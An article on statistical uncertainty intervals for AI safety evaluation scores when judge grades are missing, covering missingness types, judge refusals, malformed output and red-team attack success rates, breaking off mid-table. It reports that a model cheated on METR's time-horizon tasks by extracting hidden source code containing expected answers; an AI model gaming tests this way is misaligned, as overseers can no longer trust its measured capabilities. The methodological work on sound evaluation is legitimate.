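# Uncertainty intervals for AI safety evaluation scores when some grades are missing

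## Missing grades, intervals and the three kinds of missingness

A safety evaluation runs an AI model on a set of prompts, grades each output and reports a score, such as the share of attempts in which the model did something harmful. An uncertainty interval is a range around that score, meant to show how much chance could have changed it. The usual formulas assume that every planned attempt has a grade. But some grades may be missing, for example because the judge (the model, program or person that grades the outputs) declines to answer, a run crashes or the budget runs out. A grade counts as missing if a planned attempt did not receive a usable one, whether or not the model produced an output.

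In an invented example, evaluators plan 500 red-team attempts, which are prompts designed to draw harmful behaviour from a model. They class 300 as standard and 200 as severe, according to how dangerous the requested help would be. An attempt counts as a success if it draws out the harmful behaviour.

| Attempts | Planned | Graded | Successes | Missing grades | Success rate among graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
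| Standard | 300 | 290 | 29 | 10 | 10.0% |
| Severe | 200 | 150 | 45 | 50 | 30.0% |
| All | 500 | 440 | 74 | 60 | 16.8% |

An evaluator who drops the 60 attempts without grades divides 74 by 440 and reports 16.8%, which statisticians call the complete-case estimate. Counting the missing grades as failed attacks gives 74 out of 500, or 14.8%, and counting them as successes gives 134 out of 500, or 26.8%. All three conventions are in common use, and the highest score is 1.8 times the lowest. Counting missing grades as failed attacks also creates an odd incentive, because a judge that refuses more often makes the tested model look safer.

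METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier AI models, faced a similar problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task (in skilled human working time) that the model completes half the time. The model cheated in many runs, for instance by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours with the cheating runs marked as failures, 71 hours with them discarded, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR could grade these runs, so their grades weren't missing, but discarding them caused the same trouble as discarding runs with missing grades. It left no data for several informative long tasks, and the 95% interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the numbers a robust measurement.

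### What an interval around the score means

The score in the 500-attempt example is an attack success rate, the share of red-team attempts graded as drawing harmful behaviour from the model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. The function has no value for a missing grade, so evaluators need a convention for handling one. Capability tests more often report accuracy, the share of a benchmark's questions that the model answers correctly. Both scores are averages of zeros and ones, so the same statistics apply to both.

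Chance enters such an average through the selection of prompts and through the randomness of the model's own outputs. Imagine that evaluators could repeat the whole exercise many times, each time with 440 fresh attempts and a grade for every one. The scores would scatter around the true rate, and the standard error is the standard deviation of that scatter. Since nobody runs the exercise hundreds of times, a formula has to estimate the scatter from a single run. For n independent grades with average p, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give it as

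SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.168 and n = 440, the standard error is 0.0178, or about 1.8 percentage points. By the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in their title), averages of many independent observations follow a nearly normal, bell-shaped distribution. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, so the usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from 13.3% to 20.3%.

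The 95% figure describes the procedure, not this particular interval. In *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) define a confidence interval as the product of a rule that, over repeated samples, has a stated probability of giving an interval that contains the true value. Coverage is how often the intervals actually contain that value, and it can be lower than the stated probability. Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage by simulation. They picked true accuracies at random, generated artificial evaluations from each, built an interval from every data set and counted how many intervals contained the true value. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the formula above contained it only 92.5% of the time.

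That shortfall arose with no grades missing, and missing grades add another problem. In the example, the interval from 13.3% to 20.3% is correctly calculated but excludes 26.8%, the score if every missing grade were a success. The formula allows for chance variation among the 440 graded attempts, and the other 60 affect it only by making n smaller.

A confidence region extends the confidence interval to two or more metrics. Suppose an evaluator reports the attack success rate together with the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests. A 95% confidence region is an area on a plane, typically an ellipse, produced by a procedure that captures the true pair of values in 95% of repetitions. Two separate 95% intervals give a weaker joint guarantee. If the two estimates were independent, both intervals would contain their true values only about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). The central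 limit theorem also applies to several metrics, but the single variance is replaced by a covariance matrix, which records how the metrics vary together.

When an evaluation uses several metrics, an attempt can also have one grade and lack another. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested language models as judges of an AI dental-hygiene coach. Each judge was supposed to give seven scores to each of 1,200 responses. One judge left out 54 of its 8,400 scores, or 0.6%. The missing scores were spread across 53 responses, so an analyst who kept only the responses with all seven scores from that judge would discard 4.4% of the 1,200.

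### The fixed set of prompts and the wider population

The "true value" depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. It may be the model's score on this fixed set of prompts, or its score on the wider population of prompts from which the evaluator drew the set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formalizes this distinction. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, uses "benchmark accuracy" for the first score and "generalized accuracy" for the second.

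On a fixed set of prompts, only the model's variation from run to run can change the score. If the prompts are a sample from a wider population, the score also depends on which prompts were drawn, so the interval has to be wider. The simple formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, gives valid intervals for the wider population but needlessly wide ones for the fixed set. In NIST's example using GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of physics, chemistry and biology questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark itself even though the evidence is too weak to show a difference across similar questions.

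In red teaming, the wider population takes some work to define because there is no natural list of attacks to sample from. Chouldechova and colleagues ask evaluators to specify a criterion for what counts as harmful, a distribution over harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker operates. The attack success rate then estimates the probability of success under that specification. Without that specification, 16.8% describes one batch of attempts, and it is unclear what else it could estimate.

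Missing grades affect both targets. If the model gave identical outputs on every run, a full set of 500 grades would settle the fixed-set score exactly and no interval would be necessary. With 60 grades missing, that score could still lie anywhere from 14.8% to 26.8%, a range known as the worst-case bounds. For the wider population the same ignorance comes on top of the luck of the draw. (A wrong grade is a different problem from a missing one: as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show, a judge that mislabels outputs can bias the score even when every attempt has a grade.)

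### Missing completely at random, at random, and not at random

Whether the 440 graded attempts represent all 500 depends on why the other 60 have no grade. The standard vocabulary goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), in which Rubin asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* calls this process the missing data mechanism.

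For each attempt, let Y be the grade, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the grade is missing, Y is the grade the attempt would have received. Let R be 1 if the evaluator has the grade and 0 if it is missing. Let X be the attempt's recorded features, such as its severity, topic or prompt length. The evaluator knows X and R for all 500 attempts but knows Y only where R = 1.

Grades are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the chance of having a grade is unrelated to anything about the attempt:

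P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1)

A budget that runs out partway through a shuffled queue fits this definition. If the evaluators put the 500 attempts in random order and the money runs out after 440, every attempt had the same 88% chance of receiving a grade. The graded attempts are then a random sample of the planned ones, so the complete-case estimate is unbiased. It is only slightly less precise. At the same success rate, the 95% interval extends 3.5 points either side of the score with 440 grades, compared with 3.3 points with 500. If the evaluators had instead queued the standard attempts first, all 60 missing grades would have been for severe attempts. The missing grades in the table don't look much like the result of a shuffled queue, which would on average have left 36 standard and 24 severe attempts ungraded, rather than the actual 10 and 50.

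Grades are missing at random (MAR) if, among attempts alike in recorded features, the chance of having a grade is unrelated to what the grade would have been:

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X)

The name is unfortunate, because under MAR the missing grades may follow a very strong pattern, provided that X accounts for it. Suppose, for example, that the judge declines to grade a quarter of the severe attempts and one in thirty of the standard ones because of the prompts' topics, regardless of the model's replies. The graded severe attempts are then typical of all severe attempts, so the evaluator can expect 30% of the 50 missing ones, or 15, to be successes. The same reasoning gives 1 success among the 10 missing standard attempts. Adding these 16 to the observed 74 makes 90 out of 500, or 18.0%. The complete-case estimate of 16.8% is too low because it under-represents the severe attempts, which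 succeed more often.

This agrees with the general rule in *Missing data*, Carpenter and Smuk's review for medical researchers, that the plain average of the observed values is valid under MCAR and biased otherwise. Coverage falls as the sample grows, because the interval narrows around a biased estimate. With 5,000 attempts in the same proportions, the complete-case estimate would still be 16.8%, but its 95% interval would shrink to between 15.7% and 17.9% and would no longer contain 18.0%.

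Refusal by topic does occur. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, used Claude to judge the answers of several Portuguese-language models and found that it refused to score two of six safety prompts, regardless of what the response contained. The category average was computed from four prompts instead of six without any warning, and they found the same fault in eight earlier sets of results. These refusals satisfy the definition of MAR because they depended on the prompt and not on the answer. However, an adjustment under MAR needs every kind of attempt to have some chance of a grade. Those two prompts have no grades for any model, so there are no comparable attempts from which to estimate the missing grades. The calculation that gave 18.0% was possible only because the judge did grade 150 severe attempts.

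Rubin's 1976 paper paired "missing at random" with a second condition, that the observed data are "observed at random". Together, the two conditions amount to a version of MCAR, which the paper did not mention, as Seaman and colleagues point out. Rubin also defined missing at random only for the pattern of missing data that occurred, whereas most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. The formulas above use the later, stronger definition because coverage describes how intervals perform over repeated use, and a different set of grades would go missing in each repetition.

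Grades are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance of having a grade depends on the unseen grade, even among attempts with the same recorded features. In symbols, P(R = 1 | X, Y) still changes with Y when X is held fixed. For example, a judge might refuse to grade an output because it is harmful. Suppose this explains all 50 missing severe grades, so all 50 attempts were successes. The success rate on severe attempts is then 95 out of 200, or 47.5%, compared with 30% among the graded ones. If the missing standard attempts behave like the graded ones, the overall rate is 125 out of 500, or 25.0%.

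This story and the one that led to 18.0% give the same table, cell for cell. An evaluator therefore cannot work out which is true by doing more careful arithmetic on the graded attempts. Carpenter and Smuk make the general point that the data alone can never definitively separate MAR from MNAR.

The classification also depends on what the evaluator has recorded. Suppose a judge tends to refuse to grade outputs that name a controlled chemical, and these outputs are more often harmful. If the logs hold only the topic of the prompt, the refusals are MNAR. If the logs also note whether the output names such a chemical, and nothing else about the output affects the refusals, they are MAR given that record. The record would still be of little use for adjustment if the judge refused every such output, for the same reason as with the two Portuguese prompts.

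Papers on language-model judges do not always keep these distinctions. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes its missing scores as not random because they cluster in particular judges and metrics and, for one judge, in longer prompts. Judge, metric and prompt length are all recorded, so the clustering is evidence against MCAR but is consistent with MAR. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how far judges' verdicts change with the wording of their instructions, reports that one judge declined a quarter of the relevance items while another declined none of them, and concludes that the missing verdicts are "not missing at random". That may be right, but a difference between two judges shows only that refusal depends on the judge. Establishing MNAR would require evidence that, among similar items put to the same judge, refusal depends on the verdict the judge would have given.

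## Sorting unscored outputs and deciding what the score measures

Evaluators can find out why grades are missing only if they record what happened to each attempt. In a results file of ones, zeros and blanks, a blank could mean that the judge refused, a server failed or nobody ran the attempt. The first step is therefore to log one outcome for every planned attempt. For an attack success rate, six outcomes cover most cases.

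| Outcome in the log | Place in an attack success rate | When that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict from the judge | Result | Does not change |
| Refusal by the tested model | Result: the attack failed | Left out if the question is how often the model's actual answers are harmful |
| Refusal by the judge | Missing grade | A result if the evaluator is testing the judge |
| Malformed judge output | Missing grade, often recoverable | A result if the evaluator is testing the judge |
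| Timeout or crash | Missing grade if the evaluator's equipment failed | A result if the tested system overran a limit that belongs to the test |
| Attempt never run | Missing grade | Outside the score if the evaluator limits the claim to the attempts that ran |

In the 500-attempt example, any refusals by the tested model would be among the 366 attempts graded as failures. The 60 missing grades would be some mixture of judge refusals, malformed output, crashes and attempts never run.

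### Judge refusals

A judge's refusal is easy to overlook because it may not register as an error. Menezes and colleagues explain that when Claude declined to score the two Portuguese safety prompts, its interface returned a successful response with a refusal flag. They searched their stored files for that flag to trace the fault through their earlier results. Providers also label refusals differently. According to *JudgeSense*, Anthropic's interface reports a refusal, OpenAI-compatible interfaces report a content filter, and Google's reports a safety or recitation stop. A program that recognises only one of these labels would miss refusals from the other companies' judges.

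With two of six scores missing, the average is very uncertain. On the four scored prompts, the model that Menezes and colleagues trained averaged 9.00 out of 10 and a competing model, Tucano2-qwen, averaged 9.75. Each missing score could have been anything from 1 to 10, so the six-prompt average could lie between 6.33 and 9.33 for the first model and between 6.83 and 9.83 for the second. Menezes and colleagues' reporting code now prints the number of scored answers beside each average and counts the judge's refusals separately.

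Refusal rates vary widely between judges. In one of the four tasks in *JudgeSense*, a judge picks which of two passages from a COVID-19 collection is more relevant to a query. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 249 of 1,000 calls, or 24.9% (the paper's headline figure is 24.7%). Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% of the same prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The benchmark covers 25 judges, and almost every other combination of judge and task had a refusal rate of zero. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a refusal rate measured for one judge or subject applies to another.

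*JudgeSense* compares a judge's verdicts under two wordings and removes any pair of calls that contains a refusal. Scoring a refusal as a disagreement would imply that the judge had given two conflicting verdicts, which it had not. Treating refusal as an extra label would be worse, because a judge that refused everything would get a perfect agreement score. The drawback of removing these pairs is that each judge is scored on a different set of items, the ones it was willing to answer.

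To deal with this, the paper recalculates the comparison on the common support, the 187 of 250 relevance items that all three Claude judges answered under both wordings. This moved the three judges' estimates by at most 0.008. The paper also provides for a refusal-inclusive figure, which counts every refusal as a disagreement and so gives the lowest possible agreement rate. The worst-case bounds were much less reassuring, since Sonnet's agreement rate could lie anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746, depending on how 130 unresolved pairs out of 500 would have turned out.

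These numbers are compatible with verdicts that are missing at random once the log includes subject matter, which an evaluator can record, although the paper claims that the verdicts are not missing at random. If the 130 unresolved pairs are the ones with at least one refusal, the 249 refused calls must come from 119 pairs that Sonnet refused under both wordings and 11 that it refused under only one. The refusals therefore depended on the item and hardly on the wording. Sonnet also refused nothing on the three tasks drawn from other sources, which suggests that the medical subject matter triggered the refusals, although the tasks differ in other ways too.

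It is harder to tell whether the refusals also depended on the verdicts Sonnet would have given. The common-support calculation is weak evidence that they did not. Haiku answered the items that Sonnet refused, and leaving them out barely changed Haiku's result, so they were not unusually unstable for Haiku. But Haiku's results don't show how Sonnet would have judged those items.

### Malformed output and abstentions

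Judges sometimes finish a response that the evaluator's software cannot read. Of the 751 relevance calls that Sonnet did not refuse, 168 (22.4%) produced malformed output. Software that counted refusals as malformed output would have reported a rate of 41.7%, and an evaluator might then have rewritten the instructions even though many of the failures were unrelated to format. Malformed output was also more widespread than refusal. For example, two of the Qwen judges had malformed-output rates above 11% on one task each, with no refusals.

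The evaluator's own instructions can be part of the problem. Sonnet's malformed rate was 32.7% for one wording in each pair and 12.2% for the other, and two of the relevance wordings did not restrict the judge to a one-letter reply. A judge that writes an explanation first may also reach the length limit before giving a verdict. *JudgeSense* allowed every judge 1,024 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) so that a tight limit would not penalise some judges more than others.

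Length limits can also truncate the answers being judged. Menezes and colleagues found that a limit of 512 tokens cut off up to 32% of a model's answers, and they regenerated all five models' answers with a limit of 1,024. A truncated answer may still receive a grade, so the log should record truncation for graded answers too.

*JudgeSense* counts malformed output as a disagreement. That is reasonable in a test of judges, since following the answer format is part of a judge's job. But a red-team evaluation uses the judge only to measure whether attacks worked. An unreadable reply gives no evidence either way, so the grade is missing.

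Many missing grades can be recovered if the evaluator has kept the raw text. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues had 14 language models judge each other's feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Of roughly 193,000 judgments, 9.7% had no label because the judge left out a field, used a label that wasn't permitted or failed to reproduce the feedback it was judging. The researchers mapped labels such as "incorrect" onto the permitted ones, matched feedback that the judge had quoted inexactly, and accepted the first line number where the judge had given a range. These repairs cut the unlabelled share to 3.5%.

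Jain and colleagues first combined the judges by majority vote, accepting a piece of feedback as valid if at least 8 of the 14 called it valid. A missing vote therefore had the same effect as a vote for "invalid". Across six models, the repairs reduced the largest error in the scores, relative to human grading, from 14.8 percentage points to 4.8.

A different rule, which rejected feedback only if at least four judges called it invalid, was largely unaffected by the missing votes. It still defaulted to accepting feedback, because a missing vote could never count toward rejection. This did little harm because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. In red teaming, the equivalent default would be "the attack failed", since that is the usual outcome. It would produce few errors overall but miss the rare successful attacks that the evaluation is meant to find.

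Some evaluators let the judge abstain. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) studied models that score answers to questions about images. In many test cases they removed or swapped the image or the question to see whether the judge would lower its score. When they offered three judges a "not applicable" option, GPT-5 mini abstained on 17.2% of the samples, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 26.1% and LLaVA-Critic-7B on 6.5%. These rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, where inputs are not deliberately damaged, but they show how much judges differ in how often they abstain.

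The researchers left out the abstentions and concluded that the overall reliability scores changed only marginally. The largest change was in the score for the judge Qwen, which fell from 0.660 to 0.607. But the part of Qwen's score that covers removed evidence fell much more, from 0.377 to 0.176. A likely explanation is that Qwen abstained on many of the cases it would otherwise have marked down, leaving mostly cases where it had not detected the missing evidence. Abstaining is a sensible response to a missing image, and a test of the judge could fairly count it as correct. An evaluator who only wants the judge's grades would have to treat it as a missing grade.

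Always giving an answer is not a good enough reason to choose a judge. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians and nine language models to mark answers to 3,800 clinical questions, with the option to abstain. The physicians abstained more often on questions they considered difficult. Seven of the nine models abstained on no more than 0.51% of the answers, and two of the strongest never abstained. The best model still agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as closely as individual physicians did, so a judge that answers everything can still be accurate overall. But a judge that guesses where an expert would abstain replaces missing grades with unreliable ones, and evaluators cannot tell from the log which grades those are.

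### Refusals by the tested model

When the tested model refuses a harmful request, the attack has failed, and the attempt counts as a failure in the attack success rate. Suppose that in the 500-attempt example the model refused outright in 250 of the 366 attempts graded as failures. With those refusals included, 74 of the 440 graded attempts succeeded, a rate of 16.8%. Dropping them leaves 190 graded attempts and raises the rate to 38.9%. The higher figure measures how often the model's answers are harmful when it doesn't refuse, not how often attacks work. It may interest someone who wants to know what would happen if an attacker found a way around the refusals.

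Deciding how to count refusals is harder in tests of dangerous capabilities. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions about a hazardous subject correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 30, its accuracy is 50% with refusals counted as wrong answers and 71% without them. The lower figure describes how useful the model is to an ordinary user, but it is a poor measure of what the model knows, because a model may refuse a question it could answer. If the score is meant to measure knowledge, the 30 grades are missing, and whether a grade is missing may well depend on whether the model would have answered correctly.

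A provider's content filter may block an output before the judge reads it. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) classes a provider-blocked response as unscoreable. That suits a test of the model alone, because the filter has hidden what the model wrote. If the evaluator is testing the whole product, including the filter, the block is part of the defence and the attack has failed. The log should record which component stopped the output so that the evaluator can apply either rule.

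### Crashes, reruns and attempts never run

How to score an unfinished run depends on what stopped it. If an evaluator gives an AI agent two hours to break into a test server and time runs out, the timeout counts as a failed attack. If the service hosting the model goes down after ten minutes, the grade is missing. Cases where the agent's own actions crash the test environment, for instance by filling its memory, are less clear-cut. The evaluator could count such a crash as a failed attack if the same actions would also make the attack fail outside the test, and as a missing grade if the crash reflects only a weakness of the test set-up.

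Rerunning the attempt is often the best remedy for a crash. Jain and colleagues reran feedback generation whenever it failed, so no outputs were missing when judging began. Rerunning is harmless if failures are random. But if long outputs are more likely to crash the software and also more likely to contain detailed harmful instructions, repeating each attempt until it finishes would replace some successful attacks with short refusals. Logging the first outcome and the number of reruns at least lets evaluators check for this.

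Small technical failures can also turn missing grades into wrong ones. For one experiment, *JudgeSense* sent items to Claude Haiku in batches of fifty, and one batch came back eight items short. If the software had matched answers to items by their order, every label after the first missing one would have gone to the wrong item. The whole batch had to be run again.

Running out of money causes a different kind of gap. In another of the benchmark's tasks, the budget for API calls (paid requests to a provider's model) covered only 44 of 260 rows for Sonnet and 170 of 260 for Opus. The software withholds its main score if fewer than 100 independent items support it, and these two runs had only 17 and 80, so the paper reports no main score for either. Whether the completed rows resemble the full set depends on the order in which they were run, which evaluators can randomise before they start.

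Cost and speed also affected which judges took part. The researchers withdrew four models because the providers' free services were too slow (one would have needed 16.3 days) and dropped three flagship models because they were too expensive. The remaining judges are disproportionately small and medium-sized models. The excluded judges don't appear as blanks in the results because they have no rows.

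### Runs with a disputed result

Some runs finish, but evaluators cannot agree how to count the results. In one extreme case, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was over 23 times as long when cheating runs were counted as successes as when they were counted as failures.

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes the tasks in the intended way. Counting it as success measures how often the model gets the scoring program to accept its work by any means, which would matter to someone worried about models that exploit flaws in their tests. Discarding the runs with cheating is right only if the model, working honestly, would have done as well on those tasks as it did on comparable tasks where it did not cheat. METR could not check this for the long tasks that lost all their data.

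An evaluator who chooses among such rules after seeing the results can unintentionally pick one that gives a convenient result. Writing the rule down before the run prevents this, but it does not make the rule's underlying assumption more likely to be true.

### Recording unscored attempts as failures

Evaluation software may make this choice without notifying the user. Noumi and colleagues tested PyRIT, an open-source red-teaming tool, and found that it recorded attempts it could not score as failed attacks. They also cite public bug reports that describe several ways this happens in at least one widely used tool. The affected attempts include failed calls, blocked responses and answers in which the model hedges while partly complying.

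The size of the resulting bias is easy to work out. Let p be the true success rate, u₁ the chance that a successful attack has no grade, and u₀ the chance that a failed attack has no grade. Successes with a grade then make up a share p(1 − u₁) of all planned attempts, and failures with a grade make up (1 − p)(1 − u₀). If the software records every unscored attempt as a failure, it reports

folded rate = p(1 − u₁)

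If the evaluator drops the unscored attempts instead, the result is

complete-case rate = p(1 − u₁) / [ p(1 − u₁) + (1 − p)(1 − u₀) ]

If 1,000 attempts have p = 0.20, u₁ = 0.30 and u₀ = 0.05, then 200 succeed, 60 of them without a grade, and 800 fail, 40 of them without a grade. The folded rate is 140 out of 1,000, or 14.0%, and the complete-case rate is 140 out of 900, or 15.6%. Both are well below the true 20%, even though only a tenth of the grades are missing.

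The two methods go wrong in different circumstances:

| u₁ (successes without a grade) | u₀ (failures without a grade) | Folded rate | Complete-case rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 18.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 19.0% | 25.3% |

The true rate is 20% in every row. The folded rate is too low whenever any successful attack lacks a grade, even if grades go missing completely at random. The complete-case rate, which drops ungraded attempts, is correct when successes and failures are equally likely to lack a grade, and otherwise it can be too low or too high. When failed attacks are much more likely to go ungraded than successful ones, as in the last row, the folded rate is closer to the true rate than the complete-case rate is.

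Folding can also distort comparisons. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 20%, but the first writes more explicit answers, so the judge refuses to grade 30% of the successful attacks on it and only 5% of those on the second. The folded rates are 14.0% and 19.0%, so the first model looks safer.

Noumi and colleagues describe the same problem using the scorer's likelihood ratio, how often the scorer flags successful attacks divided by how often it flags failed ones. Folding multiplies this ratio by (1 − u₁)/(1 − u₀), or about 0.74 in the first row of the table, so a flag becomes weaker evidence that an attack succeeded.

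They expect u₁ to exceed u₀ in practice, arguing that responses are more likely to be blocked, truncated or hedged when the attack is working. This is plausible for those outcomes, but they do not support it with measured values of u₁ and u₀, and it may not hold for other outcomes. A judge that refuses certain prompts regardless of the answer, as Claude did with the two Portuguese ones, is equally likely to skip successes and failures on those prompts. If the software treats timeouts as unscoreable, an agent that keeps trying a hopeless attack until time runs out may push u₀ above u₁. If the log records why each output went unscored, the evaluator can make a different assumption for each cause.

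Noumi and colleagues propose keeping "unscoreable" as a separate outcome, alongside confirmed and rejected attacks, and reporting how many attempts it covers. Their procedure assigns it when a call fails, the provider blocks the response, the budget for a second judge runs out, or that judge abstains or changes its verdict after the grading instructions are reworded. In the 500-attempt example, the evaluator would report 74 successes, 366 failures and 60 missing grades, with the 60 broken down by cause and by severity.

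## Checking whether grades are missing at random

Once the log has an outcome for every planned attempt, evaluators can check whether the graded attempts represent the rest. They can sometimes rule out MCAR from the log alone, because under MCAR the features recorded for every attempt should not differ systematically between graded and ungraded attempts. Whether MAR holds also depends on the missing grades, so evaluators need an extra assumption or new grades to test it.

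### Missing rates across recorded features

The simplest check compares how often grades are missing in different groups of attempts. In the 500-attempt example, 10 of the 300 standard attempts have no grade (3.3%), compared with 50 of the 200 severe ones (25.0%). Under MCAR, the two groups would share one underlying rate, which the evaluator can estimate from all the attempts together as 60 out of 500, or 12%. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then

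SE = √( 0.12 × 0.88 × (1/300 + 1/200) ) = 0.0297

The observed difference, 0.217, is 7.3 times the standard error. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the grades are not missing completely at random.

Evaluators can make the same comparison for topic, prompt length, tested model and the wording of the judge's instructions, or put all of these into one logistic regression that predicts whether a grade is missing. With 20 irrelevant features, about one will look significant at the 5% level by chance, so a single weak result is little evidence of a real association. Features that predict both missingness and success, as severity does here, matter most because leaving them out of an adjustment biases the score.

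Comparing missing rates between groups doesn't test MAR, which concerns whether successes and failures within each group are equally likely to be missing grades. Equal missing rates wouldn't establish MCAR either. If the 60 missing grades had been for 36 standard and 24 severe attempts, the missing rate would be 12% in both groups, so the comparison would show no difference even if all 60 attempts had succeeded.

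### Little's test

The best-known test of MCAR, which the statistician Roderick Little published in 1988, extends this comparison to data with several measurements per subject. As Li (2018) explains in *Little's Test of Missing Completely at Random*, the analyst first sorts the subjects into patterns, each with the same measurements present and the same ones missing. The test then compares the averages within each pattern with the averages estimated from the whole data set:

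d² = Σⱼ nⱼ (ȳⱼ − μ̂ⱼ)ᵀ Σ̂ⱼ⁻¹ (ȳⱼ − μ̂ⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of subjects in pattern j, ȳⱼ holds the averages of the measurements present in that pattern, μ̂ⱼ holds the estimated overall means of those measurements, and Σ̂ⱼ is their estimated covariance matrix. Under MCAR the patterns differ only by chance, and d² approximately follows a chi-square distribution. Its degrees of freedom equal the number of measurements present in each pattern, summed over all patterns, minus the number of measurements in the study.

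In the 500-attempt example, the two measurements are severity and the grade. One pattern has both and the other has only severity, which gives (2 + 1) − 2 = 1 degree of freedom. The statistic from Little's test is 53.2, almost exactly the square of the 7.3 found above, because the test can compare only the share of severe attempts, which is 34% among those with a grade and 83% among those without. Li notes that the test does not suit categorical variables, so the simple comparison is better for pass-or-fail grades. Little's test is more useful when each output receives several numerical scores.

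A significant result rules out MCAR, but a non-significant one does not establish it, because the test checks only for differences in averages. Newer tests detect more. The test in *A generalization of a U-statistics-based MCAR Test* (2025) did best of three in simulations at detecting departures from MCAR that earlier tests had missed or barely detected. But some departures are undetectable by any test, such as the case of 36 standard and 24 severe attempts, all of them successes. *Optimal nonparametric testing of Missing Completely At Random* (Berrett and Samworth, 2022) identifies exactly which departures are detectable and gives tests that detect all of them, given enough data.

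An extension of Little's test checks whether the patterns still differ among subjects with the same recorded features, which seems closer to a test of MAR. Li demonstrates it on fictional blood tests for 371 people, of whom only 122 have all four measurements. The original test rejects MCAR (p = 0.028). After allowing for weight, age and sex, the extended test finds no significant difference (p = 0.32), and Li concludes that missingness can reasonably be viewed as depending only on those features. The result is weaker support than Li's conclusion suggests, because the extended test has 84 degrees of freedom here, and Li acknowledges that adding features can make it less able to detect a real difference.

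The extension cannot test anything when the score is an attack success rate. The grade is the only measurement that can be missing, so attempts without a grade have no measurement to compare, and the formula gives zero degrees of freedom.

### Why the observed data cannot settle the question

Writing down the probability of each log entry shows where the information runs out. For severe attempts, let q be the chance that a grade is missing, g the success rate among graded attempts and m the success rate among those with missing grades. The log can contain three kinds of entry:

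- a graded success, with probability (1 − q) × g
- a graded failure, with probability (1 − q) × (1 − g)
- a missing grade, with probability q

The counts of 45, 105 and 50 are most probable when q = 0.25 and g = 0.30. None of the three probabilities depends on the rate m, so changing m doesn't change how probable the counts are. MAR is the claim that m equals g, so the log contains no evidence for or against it.

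The evaluator can fill in the 60 missing grades in very different ways without changing a single recorded number:

| Successes among the 60 missing | Overall success rate | Severe successes without a grade | Severe failures without a grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.8% | 0 of 45 (0%) | 50 of 155 (32%) |
| 16 (15 severe, 1 standard) | 18.0% | 15 of 60 (25%) | 35 of 140 (25%) |
| 60 | 26.8% | 50 of 95 (53%) | 0 of 105 (0%) |

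The middle row is MAR. In the top row the judge skips only failures, and in the bottom row it skips only successes.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved the general result in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. Any fitted model in which missingness depends on the unseen values can be split into two parts. The first describes the observed data, including which values are missing, and the second describes the unseen values given the observed data. Only the first part affects how well the model fits, so an analyst can replace the second with the distribution that MAR implies and get a MAR model that fits exactly as well as the original.

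Statisticians sometimes test MAR against a particular MNAR model. Molenberghs and colleagues point out that such a test is valid only if the MNAR model is correct, which can be checked only against the observed data.

One example is a survey that the Slovenian government carried out a month before the vote on independence from Yugoslavia. It was used to estimate the share of people who both favoured independence and planned to vote, but many respondents answered "don't know". The estimate was 69.4% when all the missing answers were counted as "no" and 90.4% when they were counted as "yes". Nine models with different assumptions about the missing answers gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%. Four of the nine had as many parameters as the data allowed, and the missing-at-random (MAR) counterpart of each of those four gave 89.2%.

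The actual result was 88.5%. Molenberghs and colleagues take this as evidence that MAR is a sensible choice for the main analysis. MAR worked well in this survey, but that is weak evidence that it would work for judges, which may refuse to grade an output because it is harmful. Also, only the vote itself, which was new data, showed which estimates were close.

Evaluators can test slightly more when an evaluation has several partly missing metrics. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) describes Rubin's version of MAR as untestable, but explains that data can contradict a stricter version, in which missingness depends only on variables that are never missing. Suppose each output should receive one grade for harmfulness and another for how specific its instructions are, and either may be missing. Among severe attempts with a specificity grade, evaluators can check whether the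 outputs without a harmfulness grade are more specific than the others. If they are, the stricter version of MAR is false, but it may also be false if they aren't.

### A second judge on every output

The tested model's output often survives even when its grade doesn't, so evaluators can run a second judge on all the outputs. Refusal rates differ so much between judges that they can often find one that grades nearly everything. Suppose they do this for the 200 severe attempts, with these results:

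| First judge's grade | Attempts | Flagged as harmful by the second judge |
|---|---|---|
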